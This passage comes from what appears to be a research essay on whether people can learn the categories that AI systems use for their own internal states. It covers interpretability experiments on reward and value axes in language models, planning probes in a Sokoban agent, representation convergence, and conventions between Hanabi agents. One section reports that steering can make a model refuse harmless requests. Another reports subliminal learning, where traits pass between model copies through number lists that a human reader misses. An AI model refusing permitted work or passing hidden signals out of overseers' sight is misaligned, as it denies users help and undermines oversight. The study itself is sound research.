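| "Hard going" | 10% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

For "hard going", the distance is 0.67 × ln(0.67/0.50) + 0.33 × ln(0.33/0.50), or about 0.06, so it is the better translation. When the robot would beep, people say "I'm stuck" 63% of the time and "hard going" only 10%, so a method that chose the most common phrase would pick "I'm stuck". But that would leave a listener much too confident that the robot had reached a dead end.

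A translator could instead aim to make the listener act correctly. If the operator helps only on hearing "I'm stuck", the translator must use that phrase for every beep for the robot to get its usual help. Andreas and colleagues recognise that the two aims can conflict, and choose accurate beliefs because they want people to understand the agents. In effect, matching beliefs compares the extensions of two messages, while matching behaviour compares part of their roles. They also prove that accurate beliefs limit how much reward is lost. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the distance is at most D, a listener who acts sensibly loses at most √(2D) of the expected reward. The guarantee is loose, since a distance of 0.06 allows a loss of about a third.

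The hardest test was a game in which two drivers who couldn't see each other had to cross a junction safely. A simulated human listener received a translated message and guessed which of two situations the artificial driver had been in. It was right 57% of the time when translations were chosen by matching beliefs, compared with 50% for random translations and 45% for the method based on what people usually say. Artificial drivers that shared a language scored 85%. Matching beliefs was the best translation method, but it still lost most of the meaning. Perhaps the agents were signalling something that none of the recorded human phrases expressed.

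### Carrying the method over to internal states

None of these studies taught people a category that a machine uses for its own states. Most of the concepts studied are about outputs or the outside world. Flattery and length are properties of text, AlphaZero's concepts concern plans on a chessboard, and the drivers' messages describe where cars are. Gemma's word for good answers comes closer because it reflects the model's own evaluations, but those are evaluations of answers.

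*When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) reports that models asked to observe their own processing 1,000 times in a row invent words for what they find. One model used "loop" more when its activations were more repetitive (a correlation of 0.44), but not when it was describing other things (0.05). This is suggestive, but repetitive text could produce both the repetitive activations and the word, since a model's earlier output becomes part of its input.

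A better experiment would vary the state while keeping the text the same. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) provides part of this design. Each sentence was labeled high or low according to how far the model's activations for it pointed along a chosen direction, and the model had to learn the labels from examples. Since the sentences differed too, the model might have learned from their wording. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) adds the necessary control by changing the activations directly while keeping the sentence the same.

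*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an experiment close to the one needed. The researchers injected directions for pain, sadness and fear into three open models while keeping the text fixed. At first, the models never named the injected state. After further training on labelled cases, they named the right condition in all 40 tasks held back for testing, so information about the injected state could affect their reports. But this training added new weights to the models, the researchers chose human categories, and the experiment did not involve teaching people.

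Suppose a language model rewarded for finishing long tasks sometimes abandons its approach and starts again. Without using human labels, researchers find a direction in its activations along which activity rises before a restart, and they confirm that adding the direction causes one. They freeze the model and train one new word, so that the model answers yes to "Are you in a [new word] state?" when activity along the direction is high and no when it is low, with the same text in both cases. They ask the model to define the word and test whether its definition can replace it. They also teach the category to people, using recordings of the model at work sorted by whether this activity was high. A comparison group studies recordings sorted by activity along a random direction.

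The people would then take two tests. In the first, they would judge whether the model was in the state in new recordings, to test whether they have learned which cases the category covers. In the second, they would predict what the model will do when researchers switch the state on, to test whether they have learned the state's role. Researchers would use the comparison group to check whether any improvement came merely from watching the model.

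The meaning of a failure would depend on where it occurred. If the frozen model could not learn the word but a model with added weights could, the state would be readable, but not through a single word. If the model learned the word but its definition failed the substitution test, it might detect the state without being able to describe it, and people might still learn it from examples. If people failed too, researchers could train a separate network on the same recordings. If the network succeeded, that would suggest that the category was too complicated for people or that the lessons were poor. If it also failed, the recordings might not contain enough information. If people passed the first test but not the second, they would have learned the circumstances that usually accompany the state instead of what it does. For example, they might mistake an agent's caution about close answers for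 caution about unfamiliar wording.

None of these failures would establish Sloman and Chrisley's claim that there is no fact about whether two systems share such a concept. The experiment can score a person's answer as wrong only if there is a fact about which states the category covers. Success wouldn't refute them either, because they could say that people had learned which of the machine's states fall under its concept but still couldn't apply it to their own states.

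## Does reward create new categories or use existing ones?

How hard it is to teach people a machine's category may depend on where the category came from. If reward only attaches an action to a distinction the machine had already learned from human writing, people probably have a word for it, such as "failing". If reward creates the distinction, people may have no word for it and would have to learn it from examples, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's ideas. The animal experiments don't show which is more common. The three-lever rats learned through reward to distinguish LSD from lisuride, but the two drugs already affected their bodies differently.

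Researchers can test this more directly in language models, because they can compare a model that was rewarded for a task with a copy saved before that training.

### Rewarding language models in a maze

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, trained several language models to navigate a maze that had as little emotional meaning as possible. Most tasks carry associations, so a model rewarded for writing insecure code, for example, also learns something about doing what people disapprove of. The maze consisted of emoji for office objects: a ruler, a card index and a receipt. At each step the model chose one of four directions. One emoji brought a reward, another a punishment, and the third marked the ordinary path. Han and colleagues call the rewarded tile Gold and the punished tile Mold, whichever emoji they used. *functional-wellbeing*, Africa's replication of the experiment,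 lists the scores as +20 for Gold, −10 for Mold and −0.1 per step on the path.

After training, the researchers recorded a model's activations as it chose its moves, sorted them into three groups by the tile each move led to, and averaged each group. The reward vector is the Gold average minus the average of the other two groups. The punishment vector is the Mold average minus the average of the other two.

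These vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.85 (1 means the same direction, 0 means right angles and −1 means exact opposites). Part of this opposition comes from how the vectors were calculated. If the three averages were equally far apart, subtracting this way would give a cosine of −0.5, even though Gold would be no more opposed to Mold than to the path. But the two vectors were still opposed when the researchers measured both from the path average alone, which would give +0.5 if the averages were equally far apart. So in the trained models, the path lies roughly between Gold and Mold.

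The geometry doesn't show what the vectors mean, so Han and colleagues tested them on material unrelated to the maze. The punishment vector made many words about failure and impossibility more likely, and it pointed in a similar direction to the model's representations of negative emotions. A model steered with it described itself more negatively, expressed less confidence, refused harmless requests and repeatedly abandoned its reasoning to start again. The reward vector had the opposite effects. Even without steering, activations on maths and general-knowledge questions lay further towards Gold on the axis between the two vectors for correct answers than for wrong ones. This difference remained among answers given with similar confidence.

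The effects might have come from associations the models already had with the ruler and card index emoji. To test this, the researchers swapped which emoji was rewarded and which was punished, and the effects followed the reward. The effects also held across model families and sizes, different reward-learning algorithms, and models with and without training to follow instructions.

Replacing reward with supervised training, in which a model learns to copy example moves, preserved most of the effects. The axis is therefore probably involved whenever a model learns which choices are right, whether from reward or from examples.

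### Why the researchers think the axis was already there

The researchers found little emotional structure when they computed the same vectors in a model that had never trained on the maze. We would expect this, since a ruler is no better than a card index to a model without that training. When they added a trained model's vectors to the untrained model's activations, it responded as the trained model had, with changes in sentiment, confidence, backtracking and refusals.

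Steering changes only the numbers that one layer passes to the next, so its effects depend on the weights in the later layers. In the untrained model, those weights had not been adjusted for the maze. The connections that turn this direction into doubt and refusal must therefore have existed before the maze training. The effects also appeared in models trained only to predict text, so the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant didn't create those connections either. Han and colleagues conclude that maze training recruited an existing axis.

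The conclusion is well supported for at least part of the reward vector, but the vector could have more than one component. For example, it could be 0.8 times an existing direction for success plus 0.6 times a new direction at right angles to it, which training had built for the maze (the total length is 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Steering an untrained model with this vector would produce the effects of the existing component, while the new one might have no noticeable effect. Han and colleagues accept that functional welfare may be only part of what reward acts on. To test for a new component, one could subtract the existing one and check whether the remainder still steered a maze-trained model towards Gold. If it did, training would have used an existing category and also created a new one.

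Han and colleagues call the axis one of "functional welfare", meaning the system's estimate of how well or badly it is doing relative to its goals. They use "functional" to limit the claim to effects on behaviour, and do not claim that the model feels anything. According to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), other researchers apply the term more broadly, to any behaviour that would indicate good or bad welfare in a being with clear moral status. In the narrower sense, functional welfare is close to the self-state category "going well" or "going badly", and it has an encoding (the direction) and a role (its effects on confidence, refusals and the rest).

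### A similar axis, found without a maze

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for something similar in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, but without first training it on a task. They looked for a direction that represents value, meaning how likely the model's current approach is to achieve its goal.

The researchers derived the value axis from a guessing game. A player rewrites a paragraph to meet a secret criterion, such as containing a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. At some point the player works out the criterion and from then on meets it on the first try. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 of these conversations in Qwen's style, using 50 criteria, and the researchers ran them through Qwen as if Qwen had been the player. In the first paragraph the player wrote after working out the criterion, they averaged Qwen's activations before and after the word or mark that met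 it, which is the point where the player has done what earns the reward. The value axis is the difference between these two averages, averaged over all the conversations.

The axis separated "before" from "after" very well for 25 new criteria, scoring over 0.95, where chance is 0.5. That test has a weakness, though, because "after" always comes later in the paragraph, so a direction that partly encoded position would also do well. The tests outside the game are more informative:

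- Qwen answered 455 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, and then judged its own answers. Just before it gave its verdict, its position on the axis separated confident cases from doubtful ones, with a score above 0.75.
- Its position dropped sharply when it changed course with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Actually".
- On 225 programming problems, correct code scored higher than code with mistakes in it. It also scored higher than the same code with all the variable names cut to single letters.

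The axis distinguished the original code from a version with one-letter names, which still works, more clearly than from a version with logical errors. The axis may therefore respond to how normal a piece of work looks as well as to whether it will succeed. Well-written code usually works, so Qwen could have one category for both.

Steering along the axis also changed Qwen's behavior. Steering towards high value made it answer "yes" more often when asked whether a half-finished solution would turn out correct, and less often when asked whether it would turn out incorrect, so the effect wasn't simply a bias towards the word "yes". Qwen also backtracked less and wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects.

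Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey then used pairs of better and worse answers to train 50 copies of Qwen, each to prefer one arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit". The preferred word had the highest value among the options in 21% of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36% afterwards. When the researchers asked a copy to use its preferred word in variable names, it wrote programs with fewer comments, as if it were more confident of the solution. Copies trained to avoid a word wrote more comments when they had to use it. Training only on word choice had therefore altered a state that also affects how the model programs.

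### Whether the two axes are the same

The two axes respond to many of the same things. Correct answers score higher than wrong ones on both, and pushing a model towards the bad end of either makes it less confident and more likely to backtrack. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey call theirs a related axis and say Han and colleagues' results agree with their own. So the two axes play the same role, at least under a broad description.

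The effects that only one team reports are harder to compare. Han and colleagues found that their axis aligns with emotions and that steering along it changes how often a model refuses harmless requests. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey found low value before answers to political questions, such as whether Taiwan is part of China. An assistant may well have learned to refuse or hedge on these questions, but this is weaker evidence of a link to refusal than Han and colleagues' steering result.

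The maze vectors may also mix how good a thing is with how well the model's own attempt is going. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey built a second direction, the boundary axis, by comparing the paragraph after the discovery with the one before the player had earned any approval. After a copy of Qwen had learned to prefer a word, the boundary axis ranked that word higher wherever it appeared. The value axis did so when the word was in the model's own answer (from 24% to 36% of trials), but hardly at all when it was in the user's question (19% to 20%). Steering a word in the question towards the good end of the boundary axis made Qwen choose it 44% of the time instead of 38%, while steering along the value axis had no such effect. The researchers suggest that the boundary axis encodes how good the thing is, and the value axis how well the attempt is going.

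Moving onto Gold involves both, since the tile is good and the model is succeeding. So the reward vector could be a blend of the two, which might explain the broader range of effects in the maze study, including those on sentiment. To find out, researchers could build all three directions in one model and measure the cosine between each pair. Unrelated directions among thousands of activations nearly always have a cosine close to zero, so a high cosine would be evidence that two directions are related. Researchers could also remove one direction from the model's activations and check whether steering along the others still worked.

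In any case, the category may cover several different states. Jhaveri and colleagues put Gemma 3 27B into conversations where a user kept rejecting its answers, and compared several indicators of frustration, including its position on a replica of the maze axis. All of them moved towards distress, but they peaked in different settings. For example, a frustration probe was highest when the user rejected ordinary requests, and a desperation probe in a conversation with a user in crisis, which contained no rejection. The researchers concluded that Gemma had a family of related states.

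### What the models had already read

All these models had learned from vast amounts of human writing before any training by reward. That writing is full of people succeeding and failing and saying how they feel about it. A model that predicts text well has to track whether a character's plan is working, because characters speak differently after failing than after winning. So it isn't surprising that a category like "going badly" was already available, or that it was associated with gloom and self-doubt. A slide in the talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* attributes evaluative representations in language models more to this modelling of characters than to later training by reward.

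If that is right, the model probably applied the category to characters in stories before applying it to the assistant it now plays. Sloman and Chrisley argued that a self-formed concept of one's own states can't apply to another system. This category would have applied to other people first and to the model itself later, much as children in Skinner's account learn their words for feelings from a community. It would also be fairly easy to translate, since it came from texts in which people describe success and failure.

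The maze experiment therefore can't show what reward does in a system without existing categories for it to use, such as the exploring robot's network or AlphaZero, neither of which was trained on human writing.

### Agents that learned from reward alone

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid onto marked targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to finish. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game over 250 million moves, starting from random weights and without human examples. Its designers had not given it a planning procedure or an explicit model of how the game works. The network performs three rounds of computation before each move, and each of its three main layers stores 32 numbers for each of the board's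 64 squares.

The researchers guessed that the network might plan in terms of single squares. They trained probes to predict from which direction, if any, the agent would next step onto each square, and in which direction, if any, it would next push a box off that square. Both depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers took the labels from recordings of the rest of the game. They trained separate probes for each layer, and probes that read a single layer's 32 numbers for a square did far better than probes that received the board itself. This comparison matters because the probes could otherwise have worked out the answers themselves.

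The answers, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the routes improved as it did more rounds of computation. In some levels the agent appeared to try an obvious route, find it blocked and replace it with a longer one.

Bush and colleagues then changed the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer they altered, compared with 28% to 34% when they added random vectors of similar size. Similar changes to a box's planned route succeeded in 56% to 81% of trials, compared with 4% to 32% for random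 vectors. The agent was evidently using these representations to decide what to do.

Since the network started from random weights, reward must have built these concepts. The researchers followed the process by testing copies of the network saved during its first 50 million moves. As the probes became more accurate, the agent began to solve more levels when it had extra time to think.

The plans probably don't count as self-state categories. "I will step onto this square from the left" is about the agent, but it describes a future movement on the board, not a condition inside the network. Similarly, a thermostat that predicted when it would next switch on would be representing its own behaviour without sorting its own states. The plan itself is an internal state, though, so a category such as "this plan won't work" would qualify. The agent replaces blocked routes, which suggests that it may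 have such a category. But Bush and colleagues didn't probe for it, and the evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mainly from examples, so a process that simply extended routes until they connected might look much the same.

Researchers could test for this category while the agent stands still. The plan can then change while the board stays the same, so the board can't explain a difference between one round and the next. They could train a probe to predict whether the agent is about to drop its current route, then add the probe's vector while the route is good. If the agent dropped the route, and also dropped routes unlike any in the probe's training data, that would be good evidence that reward alone had built a category for failing plans.

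The categories the researchers found are easy to put into words, but this doesn't show that reward builds concepts much like ours. The researchers chose the two questions in advance, and a probe can only find what it was designed to detect. Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero without choosing human concepts first, and they struggled to describe some of the concepts they found. The Kempner Institute's *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* gives independent evidence of overlap with other animals, at least in behaviour. It describes reward-trained agents whose behaviour in an open arena resembles that of foraging insects and rodents. Learners that face similar problems may reach similar solutions, even if none of them has learned from human text.

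### Recruited, reshaped or newly built

Reward training could affect a self-state category in three ways, and each would produce a different result when we compare the model before and after training.

| Hypothesis | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited | A probe can read the category, and steering along it already has its usual effects | States from the new task join the category, and the old members stay |
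| Reshaped | A probe can read the category, but it covers different states or has different effects | Some old members have left, or the category affects something it didn't affect before |
| Newly built | A probe does no better than one that receives only the raw input, and steering has no organised effect | The probe and the steering both work |

Training may move a category to a new direction without changing its members or effects. A probe fitted to the old model would then fail on the new one, and the category would seem to have vanished. Researchers therefore need to fit a new probe to each version as well as try the same probe on both.

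The maze results fit recruitment best. In Africa's replication, the reward and punishment vectors of Qwen3-14B had a cosine of +0.15 early in training and −0.86 later, so they came to point in largely opposite directions as the model mastered the task. In Llama-3.1-8B, which never mastered the maze, the cosine stayed at +0.09. The smaller Qwen3-4B had a cosine of −0.54, but this is weak evidence by itself. If Africa pooled the groups as Han and colleagues did, three equally separated groups would give about −0.5.

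Some evidence also points to reshaping. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey scored about 57,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, in both the finished Qwen3-8B and an earlier version trained only to predict text. In the finished model, a third of the prompts in the highest-value quarter asked it to extract information from a passage, compared with none in the lowest quarter. The earlier version showed no such pattern. Training the model to be an assistant seems to have changed which requests count as going well. But if the researchers used the finished model's value axis for both versions, the earlier one might have had the same pattern along a different direction.

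Jhaveri and colleagues partly addressed this problem by also measuring behaviour. They fine-tuned Gemma in several ways, for instance on its own correct maths solutions written in a calm tone. They then gave the original and fine-tuned versions the same conversations, each with seven rejections. The rejections had raised the original's frustration reading by 1.2 standard deviations. Every fine-tuned version had a reading 0.3 to 1.1 standard deviations lower than the original's, and each was also less likely to break a rule when it had the chance. A change of direction alone would not explain the better behaviour. But most versions also behaved better after conversations without rejections, so much of the improvement wasn't specific to frustration.

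A category can also gain a role while its encoding stays put. Jhaveri and colleagues cite work by Berg and Kaiser on OLMo, whose developers released copies from several stages of training. The directions for good and bad were almost the same in the copy that had only learned to predict text as in the later ones. In the 32-billion-parameter version, though, these hidden states had almost no influence on the model's choices at first, and acquired it during training on preferred and rejected answers. Whether we call that recruitment or reshaping is partly a matter of taste. An outsider who knew only the early model would have been able to read the state but would have been wrong about what it does. (Training of this kind also changes what a model is ready to say about itself, which is a separate matter.)

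Only the Sokoban agent clearly supports the third hypothesis, and its categories are probably not about its own internal states. A fairer comparison would train two networks of the same kind on the maze, one starting from random weights and the other already trained on text. The first would have no existing sense of success for reward to use. If it still developed a direction along which activation was high when it was doing well, and if this direction also made it bolder or more cautious in a second task, reward alone would have produced something like "going well". If the direction affected nothing outside the maze, the broad effects that Han and colleagues found would come more from human writing than from reward.

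## Do different training histories give different categories?

Two networks trained on the same maze from different random starting weights might both learn to represent that they are doing well, but a probe trained on one would probably fail on the other. This is partly because a network can hold the same information in many different arrangements, and which one it ends up with depends on chance.

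### Why encodings vary

Suppose a tiny version of the exploring robot's network has two hidden units between its inputs and its output. The first measures how slowly the robot is moving and the second how much new ground it is covering. The next layer multiplies the first by 3 and the second by −2 and adds the results, and the robot asks for help if the total is positive. An engineer then swaps the two units and swaps the next layer's weights to match.

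| Network | First unit | Second unit | Next layer's weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 (slowness) | 1 (new ground) | 3 and −2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Units and weights swapped | 1 (new ground) | 2 (slowness) | −2 and 3 | −2 + 6 = 4 |
| Only the units swapped | 1 (new ground) | 2 (slowness) | 3 and −2 | 3 − 4 = −1 |

The first two networks give the same total in every situation, so no test of the robot's behaviour could distinguish them. But a probe trained on the original to report "slow" whenever the first unit exceeds 1.5 would be wrong about the second network. In the third, the later layer is mismatched to the earlier one, so the robot doesn't ask for help when it needs it.

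The number of possible orders grows from two for two units to 3,628,800 for ten. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that reordering the units leaves the output unchanged in all simple networks of this type. In many of them, multiplying a unit's activation by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten also preserves the output. Training usually starts from random weights and takes its examples in random order, and this randomness determines which of the equivalent encodings the network learns.

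Reordering a network's units can't change a category's extension or role. The first two robots ask for help in exactly the same situations, and the same operator responds. But separately trained networks may differ in more than the order of their units. For example, different penalties for mistakes move the boundary between "sure" and "unsure", and bad luck early in training can move it even when the penalties are the same. Only measurement can show how much real networks differ in these ways.

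### The case for convergence

Some researchers expect the differences to shrink as networks improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and text are shadows of the same reality, which a good enough learner should recover.

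They argue that networks that learn many tasks have less room to differ, because there are fewer ways to do a thousand tasks well than to do ten. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best solution, if there is one. And because networks tend towards simple solutions, they should avoid most of the complicated alternatives that would work equally well.

Huh and colleagues also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. They consider networks that learn which things tend to occur together. In such a network, the similarity between the representations of a and b comes to equal, apart from a constant,

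ln [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If thunder and lightning each occur 10% of the time and occur together 8% of the time, the similarity is ln(0.08/0.01), or about 2.1. A network trained on pictures and another trained on text would both arrive at this number, as long as every event had exactly one picture and one description. Colours offer a real example. Networks that learn from which colours appear together in images, and networks that learn from text, both arrange colours roughly as human vision does.

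Huh and colleagues tested the idea on real models by comparing nearest neighbours. They took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they listed the ten others that a vision model placed closest to it, and they did the same for the captions with a language model. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Reordering a network's units doesn't change which items are close together, so this method ignores the kind of difference in the two-unit example. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and chance gives about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

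The argument also applies to some self-state categories. A system that answers many kinds of question, under many different penalties, would benefit from tracking how likely it is to be right. That likelihood is a matter of fact however the system is built, so capable systems should all come to track it. Language models have also learned from mostly the same human writing, which may be why maze training recruited a similar axis of functional welfare in several model families.

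The exploring robot is a less promising case. Huh and colleagues apply their argument only to systems that do many tasks, and accept that a system built for one task may rely on shortcuts. They also assume in their derivation that all the networks observe the same events. Two language models can read the same text, but each can monitor only its own activations, so their self-state categories would converge only if the states were alike.

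### Newer evidence on convergence

Later studies have narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can look more alike by chance. Wider networks score higher on some similarity measures even when they have nothing in common. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so a high score by chance is more likely. Gröger and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by shuffling which caption went with which image. After they corrected for it, the trend towards overall similarity largely disappeared, but the models still agreed on which items were neighbours.

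Even that agreement may be coarse. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, because the collection contains nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the overlap between a vision model's nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, a car's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model. The overlap was still far greater than chance would produce, and it held steady when the neighbourhood grew in proportion to the collection. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes part of the fall to the measure itself, since the ten nearest items are closer in a larger collection. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that the models agree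 on fine detail.

Koepke and colleagues also found that pairs of models with the same kind of input, such as two vision models, continued to agree as the collection grew. This result is more relevant to self-state categories than the comparison between images and text, because the systems researchers most want to compare are usually two language models or two robots.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gives the convergence view more support. The researchers joined all the items in each model into a single tree, using the shortest possible links, and counted the links that two models shared. More capable models shared more links, so the agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods. The agreement was much weaker when the lengths of the links also had to match. Models thus seem more alike in which items they place together than in how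 far apart they place them.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, reports that the models converge in how they represent their inputs but not in the processing that turns those representations into action. Networks with random weights were even more alike than trained ones, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from a shared design. If the study is right, two models could both represent a question as hard, but one might then guess while the other declined to answer.

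*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but says there is no consensus about what the models are converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similarity between two representations doesn't settle what either of them is about. For instance, the two classifiers described earlier have identical categories, but one is for planning and the other is for battery temperature and memory use. On present evidence, it is reasonable to expect capable language models to share broad categories such as "going badly", but much less reasonable to expect them to draw the same fine distinctions.

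### How much do separate runs differ?

The most direct way to measure the effect of chance is to train the same design several times and change only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares how such models predict the next word. During training, the models' predictions quickly became similar, then moved sharply apart. They then slowly became similar again, sooner in larger models and not at all in the smaller ones. The models also agreed more on common words and grammatical words than on rare words and words with more content.

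In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) trained small language models of five sizes with nine new seeds each, bringing the total to fifty runs with the five that already existed. Training followed a highly consistent course, with a few outliers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the released models meant to differ only in their starting weights had the same starting weights, so comparing them can't show what starting weights contribute.

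Runs look much less alike at the level of single neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared every pair of neurons across five versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, over 100 million tokens of text. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had a counterpart that consistently responded to the same inputs. These shared neurons do seem to matter, since *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) found that disabling such neurons significantly changed a model's predictions. A neuron without a counterpart needn't represent anything unusual, because another network could spread the same information over several neurons.

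Sparse autoencoders are one tool for dealing with that problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something the model represents. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same activations with different random seeds. They counted a feature as shared if its closest match in the other autoencoder pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). For Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 features. For the much larger Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders had 131,000 features each and shared only 30%. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight, and some of those were easy to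 interpret.

These figures show that a model's activations can be divided up in more than one plausible way. Someone who names a model's categories after a single autoencoder run could easily have got different names from another run. The figures don't show whether networks form different concepts in different training runs, because the language model was the same each time and only the autoencoder changed.

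The missing features may also matter less than their number suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, perhaps because these autoencoders were smaller. Paulo and Belrose had found that overlap falls as the number of features grows. The unstable features, which hardly ever reappeared, mostly responded to details such as punctuation and fragments of words. Removing them had little effect on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as they did stable features. Together, the unstable features also covered much the same region of activations in every run. Two surveyors could likewise describe the same field using different axes, one using north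 and east and the other north-east and north-west.

### Hidden traits that pass between copies

Sometimes a network can use another's output in a way that depends on their shared history. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment devised by Cloud and colleagues (2025). Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers. They then train a student model on the numbers without showing it the instruction, and the student becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

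Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models. Their theory explains why a shared starting point would help. A weight change that makes a model express a love of cats also slightly changes which numbers it tends to produce. When a student with the same starting weights learns to imitate those numbers, each training step tends to move its weights in the teacher's direction, which also makes it more likely to express a love of cats. In a student with different starting weights, the easiest way to imitate the numbers may not change what it says about cats.

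The order of the units can't be the whole explanation. Training adjusts each unit according to its connections, regardless of its position, so a reordered copy of the teacher should learn about as well as an exact copy. If separately trained models learn less from each other's numbers, they must also differ in some other way, such as which of their internal directions overlap.

Tang and colleagues measured how much a shared history matters by training thousands of small students. They counted the students that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any comparison student, and measured how much that probability rose in those students relative to matched comparisons.

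| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Students above every comparison | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared starting weights therefore help a great deal but aren't necessary. This counts against *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which compares the teacher to a random network and concludes that the student must start from the same weights. Tang and colleagues also tested how much of the effect comes from how often the teacher uses each number. They replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that matched only those frequencies. The random lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, another model family. Models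 trained on similar text may have similar associations with particular numbers, which could explain why some of the effect transfers to a student with different starting weights.

Other results also show that the effect is fragile. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher whose answers to unrelated instructions made a student from the same model better at counting letters. A student from a different model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its comparison. Nief and colleagues found that a student may not show the trait in a new context. One student trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with that instruction and in 13% with no opening instruction. They attribute the whole phenomenon to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. However, Tang and colleagues also produced it in a small model by training all the weights.

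The traits in these experiments were mostly preferences for animals, trees or colours, not categories for the model's own states. But the results suggest that a model's state could leave traces in its output that a close copy picks up and a human reader or an unrelated model misses.

### Conventions that work only with training partners

In the card game Hanabi, players can see everyone's cards except their own, and they work together to play the cards in order by giving each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank. Agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves can score better than people by using conventions they develop in training. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), the hint "blue" means that the partner should play the first card from the left. The convention fails when the partner comes from another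 training run and takes the hint to be about blue cards. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) calls such conventions "arbitrary handshakes", and *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) still treats the failure with unfamiliar partners as a central problem in the field.

Reward doesn't prevent this, because different conventions can earn the same score. Suppose a team used the five colours to stand for the five positions in a player's hand. There are 120 equally good ways to pair them, so two teams trained separately would choose the same one about once in 120 times. One remedy is to shuffle the colours differently for each partner during training, so that no convention can depend on a particular colour. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports that this significantly improved scores between separately trained agents. Shuffling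 didn't rule out every private convention, because a team could still use a hint of any colour to mean one particular move.

The layers of a single network are in a similar position to these partners. They learn together, and training doesn't reward them for using a code that another network's layers could read. The bottom row of the two-unit table shows what happens when layers with different codes are combined.

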